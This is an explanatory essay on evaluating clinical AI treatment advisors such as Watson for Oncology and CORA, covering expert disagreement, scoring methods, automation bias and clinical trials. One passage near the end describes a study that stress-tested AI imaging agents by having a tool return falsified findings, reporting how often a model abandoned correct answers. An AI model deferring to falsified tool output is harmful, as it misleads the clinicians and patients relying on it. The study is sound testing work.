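In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) let experts disagree with the reference standard and kept the disagreements as data. They invented 500 lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment and one of four labels. "Supported" means the evidence favors the treatment and the record is complete enough to tell. "Partially supported" means the treatment makes sense but an oncologist should first consider something about the patient, such as frailty. The other labels are "unsupported" and "insufficient information".

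Two oncologists with tumor board experience labeled 50 of the cases without seeing the reference labels or each other's answers. One matched all 50 reference labels, and the other matched 34, for a kappa of 0.553.

| Reference label | Cases | Matched by the second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 20 | 19 |
| Partially supported | 10 | 8 |
| Supported | 10 | 6 |
| Insufficient information | 10 | 1 |

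Fifteen of the 16 differences were about whether there was enough information or which treatment was best. In seven, the record lacked facts such as the patient's earlier treatment. The first oncologist followed the written definitions, which required those facts, while the second thought the genetic evidence was enough. Supplying the facts might have ended these disagreements.

Three other differences involved crizotinib, a drug for lung tumors with a rearrangement of the ROS1 gene. The label depended on whether an oncologist considered regulatory approval for such tumors or whether the drug was the best choice available. Two more involved patients who were too ill to manage much of daily life. One oncologist wanted further review, and the other was willing to decide based on how well patients tolerate the particular drug. These five look more like defensible differences.

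The study probably overstates how often oncologists disagree on ordinary cases, because the researchers chose 30 of the 50 cases from those on which AI systems had disagreed. Some of the gap between the two oncologists may also come from how they read the instructions. The first oncologist's perfect score shows that a careful reader can apply the definitions, but not that the definitions describe the best care.

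In the same study, the researchers tested eight setups of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, on the 60 cases where the reference label was "partially supported". The models had a definition of that label but failed to use it in 83 to 100 percent of these cases. One setup labeled 31 of the treatments supported and the other 29 unsupported. It still scored 90 out of 100 on the study's overall safety score, which gave these cases little weight.

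*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower agreement in an audit of 124 urology consultations. An AI auditor flagged possible problems in the transcripts. Three academic urologists then judged which flags were meaningful, applying the same guidelines to the same transcripts. Their agreement was only "slight to fair", which means a kappa of 0.40 or less on the usual scale. The AI auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the reference standard.

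Missing information may explain part of that result. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), four of whom also worked on the audit, warn in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* that a transcript captures only the reasoning a doctor speaks aloud. It can leave out examination findings, scans and the patient's history, so each reviewer has to guess how much these mattered.

The largest of these analyses uses HealthBench, OpenAI's test of replies in health conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas examined 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether a reply met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in the grades, so differences in strictness were not the main cause of disagreement. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent depended on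 the individual case and on how a particular physician responded to it.

For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty was present.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made practically no difference. But the physicians were judging replies, not choosing treatments, and two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply should admit uncertainty. Of the seven groups of criteria, the one on hedging produced the least disagreement. The result therefore doesn't show that contested cases hardly matter or that evaluators only need to write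 better case descriptions.

The type of uncertainty also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Because 94 percent of the cases had exactly two graders, a split could mean that one of them had made a mistake or that physicians in general were divided. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent. Filling gaps in the case descriptions is still a sensible first step, because it takes little effort and removes avoidable disagreements.

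### Scoring methods that keep the disagreement

An evaluator who has several independent answers to each case can report accuracy by level of expert agreement. Elangovan and colleagues explain the reason with a biased coin. If a proportion p of experts choose the majority answer, another expert of the same kind will match it with probability p:

expected accuracy of an expert = p

When experts split three to two, a good doctor should score about 60 percent. Someone who picks between the two answers by coin toss will score about 50 percent. If a test has many such cases, a weak advisor can score almost as well as an expert.

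The test used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled. Three other radiologists and several AI models read the same images. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of real findings a reader catches with the share of the reader's positive calls that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Finding | Agreement among the five | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
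| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | All 5 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| | All X-rays | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Medical devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| | All 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| | All X-rays | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Overall, Gemini 3 seems about as good as the radiologists at recognizing an enlarged heart, but it does much worse than they do on the X-rays where all five had agreed. That gap is uncertain, because only about 6 of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. In simple accuracy, the radiologists scored 98 percent and the model 91 percent. The result for medical devices is more reliable, since about 158 of the 345 unanimous X-rays showed one. For devices, the model did much worse than the radiologists on the unanimous X-rays and slightly better on the disputed ones.

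Elangovan and colleagues want evaluators to report how many experts answered each case and how many cases fall at each level of agreement. This method is good at exposing incompetence on clear cases but gives little evidence about whether the advice on contested cases was acceptable. If all the experts come from one hospital, they may be unanimous because they share a habit.

For treatment decisions, an evaluator can instead give full credit for any answer in an acceptable set. The colon cancer patient's set would contain FOLFOX and CAPOX. The evaluator also has to decide how close a match must be. Zhang and colleagues compared drugs by exact name and by class, so a recommendation of capecitabine matched a reference answer of fluorouracil by class but not by name.

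An evaluator can compare the advisor with the spread of expert answers without needing a correct answer, by measuring how often pairs of experts agree and how often the advisor agrees with each expert. Abou Mrad and colleagues, who write about AI systems that grade other AI systems, recommend testing whether the system falls within the range of clinicians' judgments when clinicians differ for defensible reasons, and reporting where in the range it falls. An advisor that always chose the most aggressive treatment any expert would accept could fall within the range on every case, yet its patients would get harsher treatment overall than any one of those experts would give.

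Structured adjudication is meant to find out why experts disagreed. The experts first answer alone, then exchange reasons and decide which differences they can resolve. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend fixing the rules in advance, keeping the original answers, and having reviewers recheck a random sample of the agreements, because both sides may have made the same error. The second review of Manipal's breast cancer cases covered only the mismatches.

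Misrai and colleagues would add an "indeterminate" verdict for cases with too little information, and would not count a justified departure from a guideline as an error. They would also judge each decision by the guideline in force when it was made. Unless experts can leave a case unresolved, adjudication can turn a three-to-two split into a false consensus, especially if a senior colleague speaks first.

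### One advisor, several scores

Suppose five experts from different hospitals each choose a treatment for the same 20 patients, and an advisor does too. These are the invented results:

| Split among experts | Cases | Advisor chose the majority's answer | Advisor chose the minority's answer | Advisor chose an answer no expert gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 10 | 9 | | 1 |
| 4–1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
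| 3–2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

By majority vote, the advisor is right in 9 + 2 + 2 = 13 of 20 cases, or 65 percent. If every answer that at least two experts gave is acceptable, its three minority answers in the 3–2 cases also count, and the score rises to 16 out of 20, or 80 percent.

To compare the advisor with the spread of expert answers, the evaluator scores each of its answers by the share of experts who chose it. The scores add up to 9 for the unanimous cases, 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 2 for the 4–1 cases, and 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 for the 3–2 cases. The total is 13.4 out of 20, or 67 percent, while pairs of experts agree 74 percent of the time.

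Now suppose the experts adjudicate their disagreements and conclude that the lone dissenter in each 4–1 case had overlooked a test result. In two of the 3–2 cases, they find that the record lacked a kidney test, so the right answer was to ask for one, which neither the advisor nor any expert had done. The other four 3–2 cases remain contested, and the advisor chose one of the two defensible answers in three of them. Its score is 9 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 14, or 70 percent.

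| Scoring method | Advisor | Average expert |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65% | 84% |
| By agreement: 5–0 cases | 90% | 100% |
| By agreement: 4–1 cases | 50% | 80% |
| By agreement: 3–2 cases | 33% | 60% |
| Acceptable set | 80% | 96% |
| Agreement with individual experts | 67% | 74% |
| Structured adjudication | 70% | 86% |

A developer could truthfully report a score of 80 percent while a critic reports 65 percent. Even the average expert scores only 84 percent by majority vote, so 65 percent is not as bad as it sounds, but the advisor scores lower than the experts by every method. The experts have some advantage in most of these comparisons because their own answers helped set the standard.

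### Does accepting several answers excuse bad advice?

One objection to acceptable sets is that they lower the standard for a correct answer. In the example, counting any answer that at least one expert gave would raise the advisor's score from 80 to 90 percent. If the panel is large enough, almost any recommendation will have a supporter. Large sets also reward guessing, as counting Watson's orange list did. A developer who sees the advisor's answers first can probably find an expert to defend most of them.

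The evaluator can prevent much of this by choosing the set of treatments before anyone sees the advisor's answers and writing down a reason for including each one. The experts should come from several institutions, because a panel from one hospital, like the one that judged Watson's treatments at Bumrungrad, could exclude good treatments used elsewhere and accept poor ones that are customary locally.

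The evaluator should also keep a list of answers that none of the experts accepts and report separately how often the advisor gives one. In the example, the advisor gave such an answer in 2 of 20 cases. A good score on the other cases should not offset these answers, because a treatment that no expert would defend puts a patient in much more danger than a reasonable second choice does.

Some evidence suggests that experts can agree on such a list. In the study by Ashrafi and colleagues, the two oncologists agreed on 19 of the 20 unsupported treatments but on only 15 of the other 30 cases. But the researchers had planted errors, such as a drug with no support for the patient's mutation, in the unsupported cases. Experts may agree less often about the subtler bad advice that a real advisor gives.

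A unanimous panel can still be wrong, and a new trial can make an acceptable treatment obsolete, so each set of acceptable answers needs a date and regular revision. Abou Mrad and colleagues also ask evaluators to report whether different defensible answers would change their conclusions. An evaluator can check this by scoring the advisor against a narrow set and then a wide one. If the ranking of two advisors reverses when the set changes, the evaluation has not established which is better.

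## Automation bias and how to measure it

Scores like these describe an advisor's answers, but patients receive the treatment their doctor chooses after reading the advice. A doctor who checks each recommendation can catch some of the mistakes that a doctor who simply follows the advice would pass on.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's advice, or on its lack of advice, instead of checking for oneself. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) traces the term to Mosier and colleagues, who divided the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is giving up a correct judgment because the system recommends something wrong. A doctor would commit one by starting chemotherapy in a lung cancer patient with active tuberculosis because Watson for Oncology recommended it. An error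 of omission is missing something because the system failed to mention it. A doctor who never considers cetuximab because Watson doesn't list it may be making one.

Complacency, anchoring and justified trust can all look like automation bias to an observer. Complacency means checking less because the system is usually right. It affects decisions only when the system makes a mistake, which may take years. Anchoring means that seeing a number or answer shifts a person's later estimate toward it, even if the person doesn't fully accept it. Justified trust means following an advisor because it is right more often than one would be alone. A doctor who accepts ten recommendations in a row could be doing any of these, and an evaluator can't tell which without knowing what the doctor would have done unaided and whether the advice was right.

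Some of this deference may have little to do with automation. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate under both labels. Watson's users had both reasons to defer, since its advice came from a computer and from a famous hospital.

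### How deference spreads one hospital's preference

Suppose two drug combinations work equally well for 100 patients. On their own, the local oncologists would give 40 of them the combination that the advisor's home institution prefers. After the hospital installs the advisor, the oncologists switch to that combination for half of the other 60. Concordance rises from 40 to 70 percent, but the increase is not evidence that either combination is better.

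Once the advisor is installed, doctors agree with it partly because it has influenced them. A hospital that measured concordance only after installation would find 70 percent and might take that figure as confirmation of the advice. To avoid this, an evaluator has to use decisions that doctors made before they saw the advice. The hospital's records also become less informative after installation because fewer patients receive the other combination, leaving fewer outcomes to compare.

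### Two measures of reliance

Appropriate reliance means taking advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring these separately, using only cases where the advice could change whether the clinician is right:

adoption of correct advice = cases where the clinician switched to the right answer ÷ cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the advice was right

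resistance to wrong advice = cases where the clinician kept the right answer ÷ cases where the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong

They call the first "relative AI reliance" and the second "relative self-reliance". A perfect user would score 100 percent on both. Someone who ignored all advice would score 0 percent on adoption and 100 percent on resistance, and someone who followed all of it would score the opposite. The commission-error rate that Roy and colleagues use is 100 percent minus resistance.

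*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and a textbook to support its answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its passages, judged whether each passage supported the choice, and could then change their answer. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

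Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians adopted correct advice 110 out of 171 times (64.3 percent) and resisted wrong advice 31 out of 48 times (64.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 51 to 78 percent). Six physicians' decisions also went from right to wrong when CORA had agreed with the right answer, so bad advice did not cause every harmful change.

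Chanda and colleagues do not call this overall pattern automation bias. Indiscriminate deference would produce high adoption and almost no resistance, whereas these physicians kept their correct answers in about two-thirds of the cases where CORA was wrong. But they could have used the advice much better, as the same counts show:

| How the physicians use the advice | Adoption | Resistance | Final accuracy |
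|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0% | 100% | 70.8% |
| As in the study | 64.3% | 64.6% | 82.6% |
| Always follow it | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Follow it only when it is right | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |

Physicians would have scored about 5 points higher if they had always followed CORA, because CORA was right in 171 of the 219 cases where only the physician or only CORA was right. Low resistance alone therefore doesn't show that someone relies on a system too much. That also depends on how often the system is right when they disagree.

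### What citations did to the physicians' judgment

The overall figures hide a large difference between advice that seemed to have support and advice that did not.

| | Physician judged at least one citation supportive | Physician judged none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Taewoo Kang, the surgeon in Busan, noticed this problem with the study Watson cited to support a taxane.

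Trusting answers with supportive citations was still reasonable. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93 percent of the time when most of them found support and 66 percent when they did not. The physicians may have been too skeptical of answers without support. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases in the right-hand column, where the physicians kept 23 correct answers but missed 33 chances to correct a mistake.

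The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions, and the 35 percent figure has a confidence interval of 17 to 53 percent. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Researchers would have to randomly vary whether answers came with good citations, irrelevant ones or none to find out whether citations cause the deference. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its decisions without CORA, and some of the corrections might have happened anyway.

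### Tumor cells and the pull of a number

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, because genetic tests need enough tumor DNA to work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with predictions from a working AI model that were highly accurate for only about half of the images.

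The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, 25 percent being the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, an expert switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that matched the AI's. In 29 others, an expert fixed a mistake after correct AI advice. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI, even though these harmful changes outnumbered the helpful ones.

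Rosbach and colleagues calculated the 7 percent from all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with CORA's figures. CORA's 17 harmful changes were 35 percent of the cases where a physician could have made that error, but would be about 2 percent of all decisions. The pathology figure may also include some ordinary inconsistency. An expert who first estimated 27 percent could easily write 23 percent two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often that happens.

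Because the answers were numbers, the researchers could also measure anchoring:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI prediction of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. A weight near one-half is sensible when the advice is independent and about as good as the expert's own judgment. But the experts also moved toward the AI's predictions when these were inaccurate, though less strongly.

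Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI led experts into error in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it, but the errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 points instead of 19. The weight experts placed on the AI's prediction also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

### When the system misses something

Errors of omission are harder to notice because the system gives no wrong advice to reject. A study of mammogram readers published in July 2026 measured them using 60 test cases, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. In those 14 cases, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly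 less closely at these images.

False alarms had no such effect. On the 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless, readers did better than they had alone. There were only ten readers, but they had a median of 14 years' experience (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*).

For a treatment advisor, the equivalent test would leave a good option off the list. Doctors might reliably reject a strange drug on Watson's list but still fail to think of a good one missing from it. A study that counts only how often doctors accept bad recommendations would not detect this failure.

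### Earlier experiments

Two experiments from 2023 showed how much bad advice can matter. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
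|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These differences are much larger than those in the pathology experiment. The radiologists did not first rate the mammograms without the AI's advice, so some of the wrong answers could be mistakes they would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. A more recent simulation with trainees, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, counts every answer that matches the wrong suggestion as automation bias, so its count can also include mistakes that the advice did not cause.

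The other 2023 experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues), gave hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was about 73 percent without AI. It rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Explanations did not prevent the biased model from lowering accuracy. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations of the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

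Experience often protects readers from automation bias, but not always. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63 to 23 percent, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. But Roy and colleagues cite an older study in which computer prompts slightly raised the sensitivity of the weakest mammogram readers and lowered the sensitivity of the six best by 14.5 points. An average over all readers would not have shown the harm to the best ones.

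### Changes of mind after Watson's advice

Unlike these experiments, the study by McNamara and colleagues that supplied the case of the 77-year-old woman involved choosing cancer treatments. The researchers showed breast cancer cases to breast specialists and to ten "novices", oncologists who mainly treated other cancers. Each doctor chose a treatment, saw Watson's options, and chose again.

| Doctors | Decisions | Changed after seeing Watson | Green or orange choices before | Green or orange choices after |
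|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast specialists | 78 | 6.4% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Novices | 339 | 39% | 75.5% | 95.3% |

McNamara and colleagues conclude that Watson improved the novices' decisions, but they scored those decisions by Watson's own colors, so any move toward Watson's preferred treatments counted as an improvement. A novice who switched the 77-year-old from hormonal therapy to CMF chemotherapy would have raised the novices' score, even though two breast specialists had chosen hormonal therapy.

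The novices changed about 133 decisions, but Watson rated only 83 of their first choices red, so at least 50 or so of the changes replaced a treatment that it rated green or orange. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but others may only have replaced one reasonable treatment with another that Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred. The doctors also saw Cota's data on similar patients, so Watson may not have caused every change.

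One of the three specialists had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering until five years earlier. She chose Watson's green option in 84 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for her colleagues. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if Watson had learned that hospital's habits.

In *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues report that a tumor board at Manipal in India changed its initial treatment decision in 136 of 1,000 cases after seeing Watson's recommendation and the evidence for it. Board members said that Watson had provided recent evidence for a newer treatment in 55 percent of these cases, a better personalized alternative in 30 percent, and new insights from patient data and clinical experience in the rest.

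The researchers describe the 13.6 percent as an "incremental advantage". The changes may have been improvements, particularly where the board had overlooked a new trial. But the researchers did not report whether patients did better or whether independent experts preferred the new decisions, so we can't tell whether Watson corrected a mistake or caused one in each case. The reasons for the changes came from the doctors who had changed their minds.

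It is also unclear whether the study's concordance figure of 92 percent describes the board's decisions before or after these changes. That figure leaves 80 mismatches, fewer than the 136 changes. If it describes the first decisions, at least 56 changes were to decisions that already matched Watson. If it describes the final ones, concordance before the board saw the advice could have been as low as 78 percent.

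Doctors deferred to Watson most at UB Songdo, the Mongolian hospital without cancer specialists, where they followed nearly all of its advice. The investigation reprinted in Scientific American attributes this account to Nan Chen of Bumrungrad hospital, whose company owned most of UB Songdo. Chen presented the deference as a success, because generalists with little or no cancer training would otherwise have treated these patients.

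### When a non-specialist should defer

Chen may well have been right. Suppose each patient has two possible treatments, and a generalist picks the better one for 60 patients in 100. The advisor picks it for 85, and its mistakes are unrelated to the generalist's. They will disagree about 43 patients, and the advisor will be right about 34 of them, so the generalist would help 25 more patients by always following the advice. A specialist who is right about 90 patients would disagree with the same advisor about 22. The advisor would be right about only 8 or 9 of those, so the specialist would do worse by always following it.

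The generalist's resistance to wrong advice would be zero. That looks like automation bias, but accepting all the advice is the better policy if the generalist can't tell good advice from bad and the advisor is right more often for this hospital's patients. Nobody had published evidence that the advisor was right more often at UB Songdo. Price warned that a treatment that is safe in New York may be dangerous where the staff can't manage its side effects. When doctors accept nearly all the advice, their agreement provides no evidence that the advice is good.

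A generalist who defers to the advisor on the choice of drug can still check whether the patient has an infection, whether the kidney test is recent, whether the pharmacy stocks the drug and what the patient wants. These checks would have caught the tuberculosis case. In contested cases, following the advisor is not a medical error, but the patient should know that other good doctors would recommend something else.

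### Testing reliance with seeded advice

The existing experiments compare correct advice with wrong advice. For an advisor trained on one hospital's preferences, the evaluator also needs to know how doctors respond to advice that is neither correct nor wrong but reflects another institution's habit. An experiment could test how doctors respond to all three kinds of advice.

The evaluator prepares two kinds of written cases. In the first, good evidence supports one treatment. In the second, experts at the home institution choose differently from experts elsewhere, and no evidence favors either choice. Clinicians record a decision on each case before seeing any advice. They then see randomly assigned correct or wrong advice for the first kind of case, and the home institution's preference for the second. A comparison group reconsiders its decisions without advice, which shows how many would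 have changed anyway.

These invented results show how to read the test:

| Advice shown | Decisions that could shift | Shifted to the advised treatment | Same shift with no advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 in which the clinician began with the wrong treatment | 42 (70%) | 10% | 60 points |
| Wrong | 140 in which the clinician began with the right treatment | 28 (20%) | 5% | 15 points |
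| Home institution's habit | 100 in which the clinician began with another acceptable treatment | 45 (45%) | 10% | 35 points |

These clinicians distinguish well between correct and wrong advice. An ordinary reliance study would measure only that, and its results would be favorable. But the advice also moved about a third of the decisions in the last row to the home institution's choice for no medical reason. If this happened in every hospital that bought the advisor, a regional habit would become common practice.

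The evaluator could repeat the last row with different labels, such as "AI recommendation", "preferred at Memorial Sloan Kettering" or "preferred by two specialists; no trial favors it". If the shift shrinks under the third label, clinicians had probably mistaken a preference for evidence. CORA's designers hid the names of guidelines and textbooks so that physicians would judge the text alone, but here the evaluator also wants to measure the effect of a famous name.

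Wrong advice should be about as rare in the test as it is in real use, because clinicians who notice many errors will become suspicious. The test therefore needs many decisions. CORA was wrong about one time in eight, and only 48 of 736 decisions gave a physician the chance to resist wrong advice. A similar study would need roughly 1,300 decisions to estimate the rate of resistance to within 10 percentage points. It should use written cases, since nobody should give deliberately wrong advice about a real patient.

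The evaluator must also record whether each clinician read the advice. Roy and colleagues tested AI agents, which are models that can call other programs, by having an image-analysis tool return false findings. One model seemed to give up only 20 percent of its correct answers, but in 7 of its 15 cases it had never called the tool and so had not seen the false finding. In the other 8, the rate was 37.5 percent. A busy doctor who never opens the recommendation would also look resistant to bad advice. Override rates, which record how often doctors reject advice in practice, have a similar weakness.

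### Does deciding first help?

Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the advice does not solve the problem of automation bias, although it forces them to think about the case and gives them something to compare the advice with. The physicians in the CORA study decided first, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. The pathologists had also decided first.

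Neither study compared this order with showing the advice immediately, so deciding first may still have reduced the harm. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 randomized trial in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both orders led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did. This supports using AI in either order but does not show that deciding first protects doctors from wrong advice.

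The best reason to have doctors decide first may be that it creates a record of their initial answer. Without that record, nobody can calculate adoption or resistance, or separate real agreement from deference. The record has to be of the decision itself. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 survey, asked doctors whether they saw a collapsed lung and then, after they had seen the AI's markings, whether the AI had made them drop a planned scan. The second answer depends partly on how well doctors can judge what influenced them. Deciding first takes time, and it would be a weak safeguard at a hospital like UB Songdo, where the doctor's first answer may be little better than a guess.

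Explanations have a poor record of reducing automation bias. In the respiratory failure experiment, they did not keep clinicians from being misled by biased AI. Sarah Jabbour, the experiment's lead author, said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Bokov and colleagues also cite a study in which AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

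RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment, suggests showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Showing probabilities could mislead users of an advisor trained on preferences. A reported confidence of 95 percent may be only the probability that the New York doctors would choose a treatment, but a user could easily read it as the probability that the treatment is best.

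Chanda and colleagues propose that a system should indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and that users should have to make an explicit check before changing their answer. Watson could usefully have marked each green recommendation as based on trials or on its trainers' judgment. A mark that made doctors skeptical of everything would do more harm than good, so the evaluator should run the seeded-advice test with and without it to see whether it reduces the shift toward habit without reducing adoption of correct advice.

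## What clinical trials can establish

Experiments with written cases can show how advice changes doctors' answers, but not whether it helps patients, because nobody is treated. To find that out, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors had the advice with similar patients whose doctors did not. The findings depend on the endpoint, which is the result the researchers choose to measure.

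### Three endpoints

For the 77-year-old woman with early breast cancer, a trial could record whether her doctor switched from hormonal therapy to chemotherapy after reading Watson's advice, whether the final choice followed a guideline, or how long she lived and how ill the treatment made her. Success on one endpoint doesn't guarantee success on another. Doctors can change many decisions without following guidelines more closely, and closer adherence may not help patients live longer.

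Changes in decisions are the easiest to count. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports that oncologists in the Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients changed only 5 percent of their decisions after reviewing Watson's options. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways* (Macheka, Ng and colleagues, 2024) adds that changes were more likely for hormone-positive tumors and for the first treatment of stage IV disease.

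The advice changed treatment for 5 percent of patients, which limits how much good it could have done, since a patient whose treatment stays the same gains little from it. If every change had lowered the patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, a large effect, the advice would have prevented one death for every 400 patients.

Other systems have changed more decisions. *The Effect of Higher Level Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Klarenbeek, Weekenstroo and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which breast cancer doctors modified 31 percent of their initial decisions, always for the better. For another breast cancer system, *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* reports that 75 percent of the changes were improvements. Both results depend on what counts as better, as did the improvement McNamara and colleagues reported among the novices.

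### Following a guideline more closely

The best-studied system on this endpoint is OncoDoc2, a later version of the French breast cancer program OncoDoc. Doctors answer questions to move through its guideline-based decision tree, which has 69 clinical parameters and 2,305 possible paths, according to *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models*.

When the tumor board at Tenon hospital in Paris began using OncoDoc2 in its meetings, the share of its decisions that followed the guideline rose from 79 to 93 percent. *Supporting multidisciplinary staff meetings for guideline-based breast cancer management* compares decisions at the same hospital before and after the program was introduced, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed. The study also found that most of the earlier noncompliant decisions had left a step out of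 the treatment plan, and that such omissions became much rarer. A program that goes through the plan item by item could plausibly have this effect, but reminding doctors of a forgotten step is different from helping them choose better between two drugs.

The improvement doesn't seem to have worn off quickly. When doctors used OncoDoc2 routinely from 2007 to 2009, only 8.3 percent of their 1,624 decisions on invasive breast cancer departed from the guideline (*Which breast cancer decisions remain non-compliant with guidelines*). A different system also reduced departures in a controlled experiment. In *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (Patkar, Hurt and colleagues, 2006), 24 British clinicians assessed suspected breast cancers both with and without computer support. They departed from the guideline 60 times out of 120 without the support and 16 times with it.

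OncoDoc2's developers also planned a randomized trial. Its registration, Assistance Publique - Hôpitaux de Paris' *Impact of OncoDoc2 on Guideline Compliance in the Management of Breast Cancer*, lists six cancer centers in the Paris area and 816 patients. The trial would randomize whole centers, because a board that used the system for one patient would carry what it learned into its discussion of the next. *Effect of guideline based computerised decision support on decision making* (Goud, de Keizer and colleagues, 2009) also reports a cluster-randomized trial with multidisciplinary teams, in cardiac rehabilitation.

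Randomizing centers requires a larger sample because decisions by the same board resemble one another. Detecting a rise in compliance from 70 to 90 percent requires 59 decisions per group under the usual formula, which assumes that each decision is independent. The plan called for 177 per group to account for the resemblance.

The trial's endpoint was concordance between the boards' decisions and OncoDoc2's recommendations, measured after half of the boards had seen those recommendations. This endpoint is defensible here because OncoDoc2 encodes a public guideline, although a local one. If the trial had tested Watson instead, the same endpoint would have given a perfect score to doctors who deferred to the New York experts on every case. The boards using OncoDoc2 also had to justify each departure from its advice, so the trial could not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of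 having to justify departures from it.

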